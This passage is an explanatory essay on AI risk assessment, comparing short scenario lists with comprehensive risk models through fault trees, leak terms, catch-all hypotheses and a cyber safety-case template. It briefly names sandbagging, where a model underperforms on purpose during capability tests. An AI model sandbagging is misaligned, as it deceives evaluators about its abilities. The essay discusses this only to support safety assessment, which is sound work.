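# Short lists of risk scenarios and comprehensive risk models in AI safety assessment

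## Scenarios, risk models and what a complete list would mean

AI risk assessment means judging what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers do much of this work before they release a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate other programs, so it could contribute to harm by many routes. Assessors lack the time and staff to study every route with equal care. They can pick a few and study them closely, or first map as many as possible and then decide where to focus.

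The large developers make part of this choice in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write that these frameworks typically set thresholds for a model's capabilities, attach safeguards to each threshold and rely on tests to find out which thresholds the model has reached. They object that a capability is only a source of risk. A score for hacking skill leaves out who would use the skill, against whom, and what would happen next.

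### From a hazard to a harm

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a hospital network. The model writes emails in the style of the hospital's management. A nurse types her password into a fake page, and the group moves from her account to the servers, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. Surgeons postpone operations. This scenario is close to real cases. Coker (2026), in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*, reported a September attack in which a ransomware group combined human and AI work and took financial data.

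The model's skill at writing deceptive messages and malicious code is a hazard, a source of possible harm. The specific sequence from the email to the postponed operation is a risk scenario. A pathway is a class of scenarios that share a route to harm. Here the pathway is AI-assisted ransomware against hospitals, whether the group gets in through an email or an old server. A risk model is a structured account of one or more scenarios, which may include probabilities and sizes of harm.

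A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch one for the risk of cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One of these is that the model cannot help a person without technical training perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Each risk model in the template combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the hospital story, these would be a criminal group, deceptive email and a hospital.

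### Risk as a set of triplets

Much of this literature takes its definition of risk from two engineers who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? One answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

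R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. The damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and money.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. A model's hacking skill is likewise the same hazard to every hospital, but the risk depends on each hospital's defences. They also thought the popular formula "probability times consequence" was misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million give the same product, but few hospital directors would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the full set of scenarios, with their probabilities and consequences, and drew it as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least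 that much.

An analyst can attach a probability or a damage figure only to a scenario listed in the table, and the curve is built only from those scenarios. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) wrote a small "c", for "complete", after the set of scenarios. He explained that an analyst wants all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones", though listing the important ones is a much weaker requirement. He also thought that finding scenarios was "part science and a large part art".

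### Working backward and forward

A fault tree starts from a harm and works backward to its causes. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method in *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and joins its possible causes below with logic gates, using an AND gate if all the causes must occur and an OR gate if any one is enough. For the hospital, the top event might be "staff lose the patient records for more than a day". An AND gate below it joins three faults: an intruder enters the network, the malicious program reaches the record servers, and the backups fail. An OR gate under "an intruder enters" joins three ways in: a stolen password, an unpatched server or a bribed employee. The analyst then reads off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that produce the top event. This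 tree has three, one for each way in. All three include the failed backups, so better backups would make each less likely. Vesely and colleagues warn that such a tree is not exhaustive, since it covers only the faults that the analyst finds most credible.

An event tree starts from a trigger and works forward. In the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, the trigger is a challenge to the operation of a reactor, and the tree branches on whether each responding system works or fails, until every sequence ends in safe recovery or core damage. For the hospital, the trigger could be a campaign of AI-written emails. The mail filter may catch them; if not, staff may report them; if not, internal barriers may confine the intruder; if not, the backups may restore the records. If the failure probabilities were 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 (invented figures, each assuming that the earlier defences have failed),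 the probability that all four fail would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01 per campaign. Each of the other four paths ends when a defence works.

Analysts often combine event trees and fault trees. The event tree shows which defences matter, and a separate fault tree shows how each could fail. The NRC's entry *Top event* describes the fault tree as identifying "all of the pathways" to a system failure, a stronger claim than the one in the agency's own handbook. A tree contains only the routes its author included. For example, neither of the trees above has a branch for criminals who enter through the company that maintains the hospital's scanners.

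### Listed and unlisted risk

For any scenario list, then,

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk.

Listed risk comes from the scenarios on a list, and unlisted risk comes from all other scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick formally represented unlisted risk by adding a row, number N+1, for "other" scenarios, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still includes this method. People have long disputed whether anyone can credibly estimate a number for that row, or show that a list is complete without it. Unlisted risk also differs from residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards. For example, a better mail filter reduces the risk from deceptive emails, and the part it doesn't remove is residual risk, but the filter has no effect on the unlisted risk from the scanner company.

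Coverage is the share of total risk that comes from the listed scenarios, which can differ from the share of possible scenarios that are listed. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that exactly ten scenarios are possible and that the yearly probability and damage of each are known.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Damage ($ million) | Expected damage ($ million a year) |
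|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware after a deceptive email | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| Ransomware through an unpatched server | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Ransomware through a supplier | 1% | 200 | 2 |
| Theft and sale of patient records | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Payroll fraud with a cloned voice | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| Sabotage by a bribed employee | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Data theft from an outside laboratory | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Tampering with drug pumps | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
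| Flooding of the booking website | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| False invoices | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |

Expected damage comes to $100 million a year. An assessor who lists only the top two rows names 20% of the scenarios but covers 90% of the expected damage. Listing the other eight instead would cover only 10%.

The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios, but coverage does not. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that the "scenarios" in a risk table are categories; "pipe break", for example, stands for breaks of many kinds and sizes. If the assessor split the email row into five, one for each group of staff, the short list would hold six scenarios out of fourteen instead of two out of ten, and its coverage would still be 90%.

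A weakness of coverage is that it depends on how risk is measured. Tampering with drug pumps accounts for 1% of the expected damage, but it is the only scenario in the table that costs more than $200 million. A list of the top two rows therefore covers 90% of the expected damage but none of the risk of a loss that large. The old objection to "probability times consequence" applies here too, and it matters most to people who worry mainly about catastrophes.

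Safeguards also change the coverage figure. If the hospital halves the risk in only the two listed rows, listed risk falls from 90 to 45, unlisted risk stays at 10, and coverage drops to about 82%. Vesely and colleagues give a more extreme example. An analyst studies events with probabilities of about one in a thousand and ignores those of about one in ten thousand. Engineers then duplicate the equipment, which cuts the probability of the studied failures to about one in a million. The ignored events now account for most of the risk, and the system looks a hundred times safer than it is.

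### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

An assessor who promises a comprehensive assessment may mean one that names every scenario. In the toy case, that assessment would list all ten rows. Vesely and colleagues thought it "simply impossible" to identify all the hazards in real systems of any complexity, and called exhaustiveness "a luxury that we cannot afford".

The claim may instead be that every scenario falls under some category. Two headings, "ransomware" and "everything else", would be enough to make this true of the table. Goemans and colleagues do something similar when they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every possible attack is one or the other by definition, so the claim needs no evidence, but it also doesn't identify any novel attack. The division is still useful because each category gets a different response: tests for conventional attacks, and monitoring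 after release, with a plan to take the model offline, for novel ones.

Or the assessor may mean that the named scenarios account for most of the risk, which is a claim of high coverage. Murray and colleagues seem to want this when they ask that risk models represent "a sufficiently large part of the risk space" and add that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled. But earlier in the paper they say their method is designed to map all possible risk scenarios exhaustively, and a reader who relies on that description will expect more than the method delivers.

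A scenario list is complete when it includes every scenario that matters to the decision, so whether high coverage is enough depends on the decision. If a regulator forbids the release of any model with an expected damage above $95 million a year, the two-row list shows $90 million and the model passes, although the true figure is $100 million. If the limit is $50 million, the same two rows are enough to show that the model exceeds it, and the regulator doesn't need the other eight to decide.

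### The two approaches

A short list lets assessors study each scenario in depth, using realistic tests and comparisons with unaided people, and lets outsiders dispute each step. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if an AI model cannot help a beginner with a basic attack on a hospital, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This reasoning applies only if the AI model fails, because success at the easy attacks gives no reassurance about the hard ones.

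Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue for the comprehensive approach. They want developers to first map the causal steps from hazards to harms, and then quantify the scenarios likely to contribute most to risk. They think safety cases cannot replace this work, because someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that makes safety credible. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive argument can hide plausible failures nobody has examined. They see the two methods as complementary, with risk models supplying evidence for safety cases.

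Murray and colleagues favour detailed modelling, but they say that one broad scheme, adapted from probabilistic risk assessment, yields a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. They also concede that adding detail can lose information. An expert who estimates how likely a state-backed team is to break into a network draws on everything she knows about break-ins, including methods she would not think to write down. When a modeller replaces her estimate with a set of specific routes, the model leaves out some real possibilities.

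Most real assessments lie somewhere between the two. Murray and colleagues combine attackers, targets and methods in 560 ways, then use past incidents, plausibility and expert advice to choose a small set. Although Goemans and colleagues are interested in the easiest attacks, they want developers to search comprehensively for unacceptable risk models before choosing. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend that companies develop many different scenarios, covering periods from months to years, and suggest starting with brainstorming. They admit that scenario analysis offers no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends largely on who takes part. Goemans and colleagues end with the same difficulty, listing "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" among the questions that often stay open. They suspect that coping with this uncertainty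 is the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

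## Why no list can be shown to be complete

Goemans and colleagues left open whether a developer can know that it has found every relevant risk model. To know this, an assessor would have to show that the list omits no scenario that matters. Engineers struggled with the same task long before frontier models existed. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018), who helped define risk as a set of triplets, looked back on sixty years in the field and identified incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Four arguments of unequal strength suggest that nobody can prove a list complete for an AI system.

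### Combinations multiply

Each new factor multiplies the number of scenarios, so the 560 combinations of Murray and colleagues become 5,600 if each could happen in ten different settings. The number of possible groups of linked systems grows even faster. A hospital with 20 linked computer systems has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of two or more, and a fault could in principle spread through any of them.

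This alone shows only that a full list would be long. An assessor can sort a million combinations into a few hundred categories, and one safeguard, such as working backups, may deal with thousands of combinations. A grid is complete in a limited sense, because it contains every combination of the attackers, methods and targets that the assessor listed along its sides. But it misses scenarios that depend on a factor the assessor didn't include as a side.

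Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, observe that the scenarios missing from risk models typically involve organisational problems, or interactions that have little to do with how engineers meant the parts to work together. The two Space Shuttle disasters are examples. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the tank and punctured the edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. The foam has no function that involves the wing, so a diagram of functions would not connect them.

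Garrick wants assessments to include more of these couplings, such as the loss of electricity, communications and site access during an accident. He also says analysts already know how to do more complete assessments and choose not to, because the regulations don't require them. If he is right, part of the incompleteness comes from a lack of effort, and more work would reduce it.

### Abilities nobody specified

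A rocket is built for one job, so NASA's engineers already knew that losing the crew was the outcome to fear, though they may have missed some of its possible causes. Developers of a frontier model train it on very general material and discover much of what it can do afterwards, so they may overlook kinds of harm as well as causes.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this point in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay gives their own views, which MIRI does not endorse as an institution. They reviewed the safety frameworks of five developers, dated December 2023 to March 2025. Google DeepMind's framework proposed to identify the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each main foreseeable path to severe harm. Collman and colleagues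 reply that there may be no such set. A model could help someone engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or can plan a long project and delegate the work. Any one of these would be enough, and a biology test would detect only the first. They also note that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step, drew out abilities that people thought the models lacked.

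An assessor could reply that harms are easier to list than abilities. Criminals could use a model against a hospital in countless ways, but most of them end in stolen money, lost records or injured patients, and a fault tree starts from the harm. Collman and colleagues accept that people can list harmful outcomes, but they object that nobody can guarantee to have found all the paths to each one.

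Another of their claims partly supports the use of short lists. They describe models as general reasoners whose abilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. If so, a test for a listed ability also gives some warning about unlisted ones, which makes a short list more useful for detecting danger than its length suggests. The list is still a poor guide to safeguards, because training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does nothing about a dangerous ability that nobody tested.

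### Attackers adapt and systems change

Criminals blocked by the hospital's mail filter will look for another way in, so the filter's success makes the company that maintains the scanners a more attractive target. Collman and colleagues warn that against opponents who exploit gaps, covering 99% of the threat surface "can translate into a 1% rate of successful defense". Suppose a hospital has 100 weak points and closes 99. If attackers choose among the 100 at random, one attack in a hundred succeeds, but if they share what they learn, almost every attack soon goes through the weak point that remains.

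That is an extreme case. The remaining route may require rare skills or a bribe larger than any likely ransom, in which case the hospital has deterred most attackers. Even then, the coverage figure the assessor calculated before the attackers switched routes no longer applies.

Lists also go out of date even when there is no adversary. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) recount in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's tank, to comply with a directive from the US workplace safety regulator. Much more debris then struck the orbiter. A later reconstruction found that the change had raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

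The same paper also contains good evidence for the opposing view. For the Shuttle and three families of launch rockets, the probability of losing the vehicle or crew fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each unexpected cause of failure after it appeared. A list can come to cover the actual causes of failure when those causes stay the same. But attackers look for ways around each fix, and developers who release more capable models may add new causes faster than they learn to remove old ones.

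### A search that finds nothing more

Assessors stop searching when they run out of budget or new ideas, and neither proves that the list is complete. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, studied a risk analysis procedure during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. He wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had found and which remained uninvestigated. But an analyst can record a type as uninvestigated only if someone has thought of it.

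An unsuccessful search is some evidence that no important scenario is missing. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that one is missing, and she asks three teams to look for it. If it exists, each team has an independent 50% chance of finding it. If all three find nothing, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to about 11%. But teams with the same training who read the same papers may overlook the same scenarios. If none of them could have thought of this one, their failure to find it is not evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. So the assessor needs to know how good the teams are at finding missing scenarios, which is hard to measure when nobody knows which scenarios are missing.

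*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a philosophy paper about scientific theories, suggests that better evidence might consist of theories staying stable for a long time while people work hard to produce rivals, theories from different fields fitting together, and funders supporting unpopular views. The author thinks science may collect such evidence over generations. Developers now replace frontier models within months, so a list of AI scenarios rarely has a long stable period in which it can be tested.

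### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick encountered the completeness objection in the debate over the Reactor Safety Study, a US government analysis of accidents at nuclear plants. In their paraphrase, the critic says that the real list of scenarios is infinite but every analysis is finite. The critic worries about the scenarios nobody has thought of, and so will never be satisfied.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that incompleteness cannot favour one option over another, because whatever people do instead of building reactors also needs a risk analysis, and that analysis will be incomplete too. This argument works only if the options carry similar amounts of unlisted risk, and Benjamin and colleagues found large differences between rockets. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, initially had about ten times the risk that known causes accounted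 for, while the American Atlas had about three times. A hospital choosing between a familiar program and a new AI agent therefore has some reason to count unlisted risk more heavily against the agent.

Their other reply was the row for "other" scenarios, which makes the list logically complete. They thought the row turned an emotional question about the unknown into a question about probability, which people can discuss with evidence, though they admitted that it looks like a trick at first. The row also makes a hidden assumption explicit, since leaving it out amounts to giving all other scenarios a probability of zero. A reader who prefers a different number can enter it and redo the sum.

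Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that no scenario in the "other" row has ever happened, because analysts would have moved it to a row of its own. They proposed using this fact as evidence in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If unlisted scenarios occur at an average rate of φ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). The probability of seeing none in twenty years is about 14% if the rate is one in ten years, and about 82% if it is one in a hundred years. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after twenty years without an unlisted scenario, favour the lower one by about six to one.

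The count for the "other" row is always zero because analysts give each surprise its own row once it happens. Suppose that something nobody had listed happens in a field every five years. After twenty years the analysts have added four rows, but the "other" row still has a count of zero, just as it would in a field without surprises. The calculation ignores the four additions, which are the evidence that surprises happen. A defender could say that each addition leaves fewer surprises behind. That seems true of rockets, but an assessor would need to show it for AI. The row also needs a figure for damage, and Kaplan and Garrick explained only how to estimate its frequency. It is hard to tell whether a scenario would cost a million dollars or a billion when nobody can describe it.

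### Catch-all hypotheses and unconceived alternatives

Bayesian philosophers of science have a similar problem. A scientist who assigns probabilities to rival theories needs them to add up to 1, so she needs a "catch-all hypothesis" to cover theories that nobody has proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* illustrates this with the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. When researchers discover a new disease, they take it out of the catch-all and give it its own hypothesis.

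Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a statistics blog post, reprints a debate first published in 1962 about the catch-all, the "something else" at the end of a list of hypotheses. Leonard Savage was content to include it and thought its probability was usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined. George Barnard objected that a hypothesis must give probabilities for the data, and "something else" gives no probability that a penny will land heads. Dennis Lindley suggested giving the catch-all a probability of ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, and making all the other probabilities conditional on nothing new turning up. Barnard replied that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

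Lindley's condition is reasonable as long as people remember it. Egon Pearson, who was also present, teased the others for knowing it at the start and forgetting it by the time they reached the answer. Barnard also worried that two probabilities may not be comparable if they depend on different lists. That worry applies directly to risk reports. If two developers each report a yearly risk of 3%, but one examined three pathways and the other thirty, the equal figures do not mean that their models are equally safe.

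*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example of how a short list of hypotheses can mislead. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. She considers two hypotheses: a careful kitchen, where each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and a careless one, where the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen over the careful one by 3.2 million to one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she had given contamination a probability of 1% at the start (an invented figure) and split the rest evenly between the two kitchen hypotheses, its probability would now be about 98%. The test results strongly supported the careless kitchen only in comparison with the one other explanation she had considered.

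Wenmackers and Romeijn also describe earlier advice on what probability to give the catch-all. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested not assigning it a number. John Earman discussed "shaving off" a share of the catch-all's probability for each new theory, but disliked that later theories get smaller and smaller shares. Shimony's advice avoids false precision, but an assessor who must compare total risk with a limit cannot use it.

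Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that history gives a reason to make the catch-all large. Mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to the modern ones. At each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

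*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if there is probably an unconceived theory as plausible as the best known one, then the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the known theories is true, deserves about as much probability as the best theory. Even after a scientist has ruled out every other known theory, the probability of the best one cannot rise above about one half. Dividing the possibilities into a claim and its negation doesn't solve this. "The Earth's rotation fully explains the Sun's apparent motion" and "it does not" cover every case, but the second predicts nothing in particular, so she cannot test it as she would a theory. Dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel has the same limitation.

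Many philosophers resist Stanford's conclusion. Philip Kitcher's answer was "give us a rival explanation", and he would then consider whether it was serious. The cathedral paper argues that Stanford's history shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that alternatives usually exist. Both replies suit science better than safety. A physicist can keep a theory until someone finds a better one, with little harm to anybody, but a hospital may learn of a missing scenario only when it first harms people. However, Stanford's examples come from fundamental theories about remote parts of nature, so they provide little evidence about how many scenarios are missing from a list of ransomware attacks, with which people have far more direct experience.

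### A leak term in numbers

The equivalent of the catch-all in a risk model is a leak term, a probability that stands for all the causes that the model leaves out. Suppose a model lists three independent pathways to a serious harm, with yearly probabilities of 1%, 2% and 0.5%. The year passes safely only if none of them occurs, so the listed risk is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 3.5%.

If a regulator permits at most 5% a year, the system passes. Now add an independent leak of 2%:

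1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.98) ≈ 5.4%.

The system now fails, although nothing about the three pathways has changed. A leak of about 1.6% is enough to reverse the verdict.

Everett and Dezfuli write the same relation for any system as

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U,

where P_K is the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes and P_T the total. They point out that a standard risk model amounts to a special case in which the analyst has complete knowledge and P_U is zero. A modelling study of nine AI-assisted cyberattack scenarios set its leak term to zero, for example.

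Their formula treats known and unknown causes as independent. They argue that analysts have studied the known causes closely, so the unknown ones are probably unrelated. But they also give a reason to doubt this, which is that poor safety management could make both kinds of failure more likely. In that case, an assessor who has been too optimistic about the known causes may also have been too optimistic about the unknown ones.

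To estimate the leak, Everett and Dezfuli start from the total. Experts often have a view of how reliable a type of system is, whatever the causes of failure. Launch vehicles, for instance, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to achieve fewer than one in 500. The leak is then whatever the known causes cannot explain:

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

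If hospitals like the one in the example suffered the harm in 6% of years and the listed pathways accounted for 3.5%, the leak would be about 2.6%. This method depends on a track record, and the most severe harms from frontier models have no comparable record.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate the leak as a multiple of the known risk. Just before the Shuttle's 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the total risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Across the systems they studied, unlisted risk ranged from nothing to nine times the known risk, and was commonly four or five times as large. Mature systems with at least 125 flights behind them had the lowest multiples. The highest belonged to systems with new technology, extreme time pressure and managers who put cost or schedule ahead of safety. Applied to the three pathways, their multiples give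 very different answers:

| Unlisted risk as a multiple of listed risk | Leak | Total yearly risk | Verdict at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.5% | Pass |
| 1 | 3.5% | 6.8% | Fail |
| 4 | 13.9% | 16.8% | Fail |
| 9 | 31.2% | 33.6% | Fail |

These multiples come mostly from space programmes, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, so they apply to AI only by analogy. But frontier developers work with new technology under competitive pressure, which makes a multiple near zero hard to defend.

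The same problem limits how confident an assessor can be in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part, and they doubted that developers could reach this. If one part of such an argument is "we have considered every relevant scenario" and the assessor is 90% sure of it, confidence in the argument cannot exceed 90%, however strong the other parts are.

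### When a partial list is enough

Adding a scenario to a list can raise the total probability of harm or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The listed risk is therefore a lower bound on the total risk, provided that the listed estimates are right. If the estimate for every pathway in the example is twice the true probability, the listed risk is really about 1.7%, and a leak of 1% brings the total to only 2.7%, below the supposed minimum of 3.5%. Everett and Dezfuli acknowledge in a footnote that an analysis can overestimate total risk. Capability tests tend to err in the other direction. Collman and colleagues stress that a test shows the least a model can do, because later users may find ways to make it do more.

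Collman and colleagues mainly object to how developers use lists. A company gathers experts, writes down worrying scenarios, works out early warning signs for each and watches for those signs. They call such plans "incomplete in potentially fatal ways", since the experts may leave out a scenario, the tests may miss a sign, and a very capable system may do something nobody could have expected. They compare managing these risks to walking through a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and have some protection from the mines they can't detect. In their view, the frameworks did best at avoiding detectable mines and largely ignored protection from undetectable ones.

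Collman and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2025 framework, in which the company promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. The same framework excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because the company didn't yet understand persuasion well enough. They reply that a poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. They want developers to estimate total risk, including the risk from unknown pathways, and to halt when it exceeds the expected benefits.

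This demand faces Barnard's difficulty, because nobody has a good way to calculate the risk from unknown pathways. Collman and colleagues accept that the number may be a guess, but they prefer publishing a wide range of uncertainty to implying zero. The leak-term example supports them, since zero is also a guess and, in that example, the most favourable one.

The best reply is that a partial list can still justify stopping. The two-row hospital list did so when the limit was $50 million, and the three pathways are enough to stop a release at a limit of 3%. A short list of well-studied scenarios can therefore be useful even when everyone agrees that it is incomplete. But the three pathways cannot justify going ahead at a limit of 5%, because a modest leak would push the total over it. Developers also use their lists to justify going ahead, so this reply doesn't defend the practice that Collman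 and colleagues criticise. A high listed risk doesn't settle every decision either. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, so the regulator's limit must already reflect what people would gain from the system and what they would do without it.

Regulators do approve systems whose scenario lists may be incomplete. NRC guidance treats "completeness uncertainty" separately from uncertainty about a model's structure and its input figures, and one of its remedies is a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Operators look for missing scenarios while the system runs and fix what they find. Rocket engineers learned in much the same way, through what Benjamin and colleagues count as 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. They could keep learning this way because each failure destroyed a single rocket. Monitoring protects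 much less against a harm so large that people cannot recover from its first occurrence.

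## The case for a few defined scenarios, in safety cases and in law

Even if nobody can prove a list complete, an assessor with a release date has to decide how many scenarios to study. People who favour a short list argue partly that each scenario takes money and time to test. To find out whether a model helps beginners attack a hospital, a team might recruit beginners, give half of them the model, set everyone realistic tasks and compare the results. Goemans and colleagues describe such experiments as expensive and methodologically difficult. If each one took a team two months (an invented figure), the team could test three scenarios in half a year but would need about 93 years to test the 560 combinations of Murray and colleagues.

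A narrow claim is also easier to refute than "the model is safe". If a developer claims that its model scored below a cybersecurity apprentice on certain tasks, critics can check whether that is true, and can object to the tasks, the scoring or the choice of an apprentice as the yardstick. Staff of the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, helped write the Goemans template. The institute's summary of it, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, reports that spelling out the argument made concrete disagreements easier to find, and that many came up during feedback. It adds that developers already make the same argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests as evidence of safety.

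In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought a safety case covering every risk over a frontier model's whole life was not feasible. They instead proposed templates for single risks, which developers could apply immediately and later combine into a full case. On this view, a short list is a starting point that developers will extend.

### The 2024 template, step by step

The template is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous even with no safeguards in place. Goemans and colleagues chose it because it is the simplest and best understood type. A developer could instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model would behave well even if it were able to cause harm.

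People who write safety cases may divide a broad claim into parts, or replace it with a claim about something similar that a team can test. For example, they might replace "the model is bad at finding security flaws" with "the model failed this set of tasks". Each move needs a side-claim that the parts cover the whole or that the substitute resembles the original. They also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail.

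The template first divides total risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The side-claim is that the division includes every major domain and that risks acceptable one by one are also acceptable together. The second part of this claim can easily be false. Ten independent domains with a yearly risk of 1% each would all pass a limit of 5%, but their combined yearly risk would be about 9.6%.

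Cyberattacks then divide into conventional and novel ones. This split covers every attack by definition, but it does not identify any novel attack. Under the template, developers monitor for novel attacks and test for conventional ones, but they test only the conventional attacks they have listed. Criminals have broken into organisations through suppliers for years, so an attack on the hospital through the company that maintains its scanners is conventional. If the supplier route is missing from the list, developers will not test for it, and they will not look for it when monitoring for novel attacks, though a broad monitoring programme might still catch it.

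The scenarios for conventional attacks cover actors from novices to well-resourced states, methods such as targeted deceptive emails and malicious software, and targets from hardened infrastructure to those with weak defences. The worked example is a model that helps a non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of scenarios, for instance with risk modelling by an outside authority. Because governments keep some attack methods secret, they suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies.

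The template's test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass marks, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on.

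Finally, the team runs the tests and asks whether a low score reflects low ability. The testers may not have tried hard enough, since better tools, prompts or extra training can raise a score a lot. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template treats these as the only two important alternatives to low ability.

| Step | Side-claim | Support in the template |
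|---|---|---|
| Total risk into domains | Every major domain appears, and the combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
| Cyberattacks into conventional and novel | The two cover every attack | True by definition |
| Conventional attacks into scenarios | The developer chose the right scenarios | Outside risk modelling or validation |
| Scenario into test tasks | A model that fails the tasks poses no concern in the scenario | Experiments and expert estimates |
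| Quality of the tasks into task choice and pass marks | Nothing else affects their quality | Assumption |
| Tasks into ways of testing | The chosen ways suit the scenario | Expert input |
| Misleading low scores into weak testing and sandbagging | No other important cause exists | Assumption |

Only one of these seven side-claims is true by logic alone. An assessor 95% sure of each of the other six, who treated them as independent, would be about 74% sure that all six are true.

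### The easiest-scenario argument

The template relies on the argument that a model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern for other attacks. Much of the safety case depends on this argument because it has to cover the conventional attacks missing from the list.

The argument needs two premises. The first is that a model that can enable one attack can also enable every easier one. The second is that no unlisted attack is easier than the easiest listed one. If both hold, a model that cannot enable the easiest listed attack cannot enable any other attack, listed or not, so evaluators need to test only that one.

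The first premise is roughly true of people, since a burglar who can open a safe can usually force a window, but it is less reliable for AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the results of testing two OpenAI models on real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
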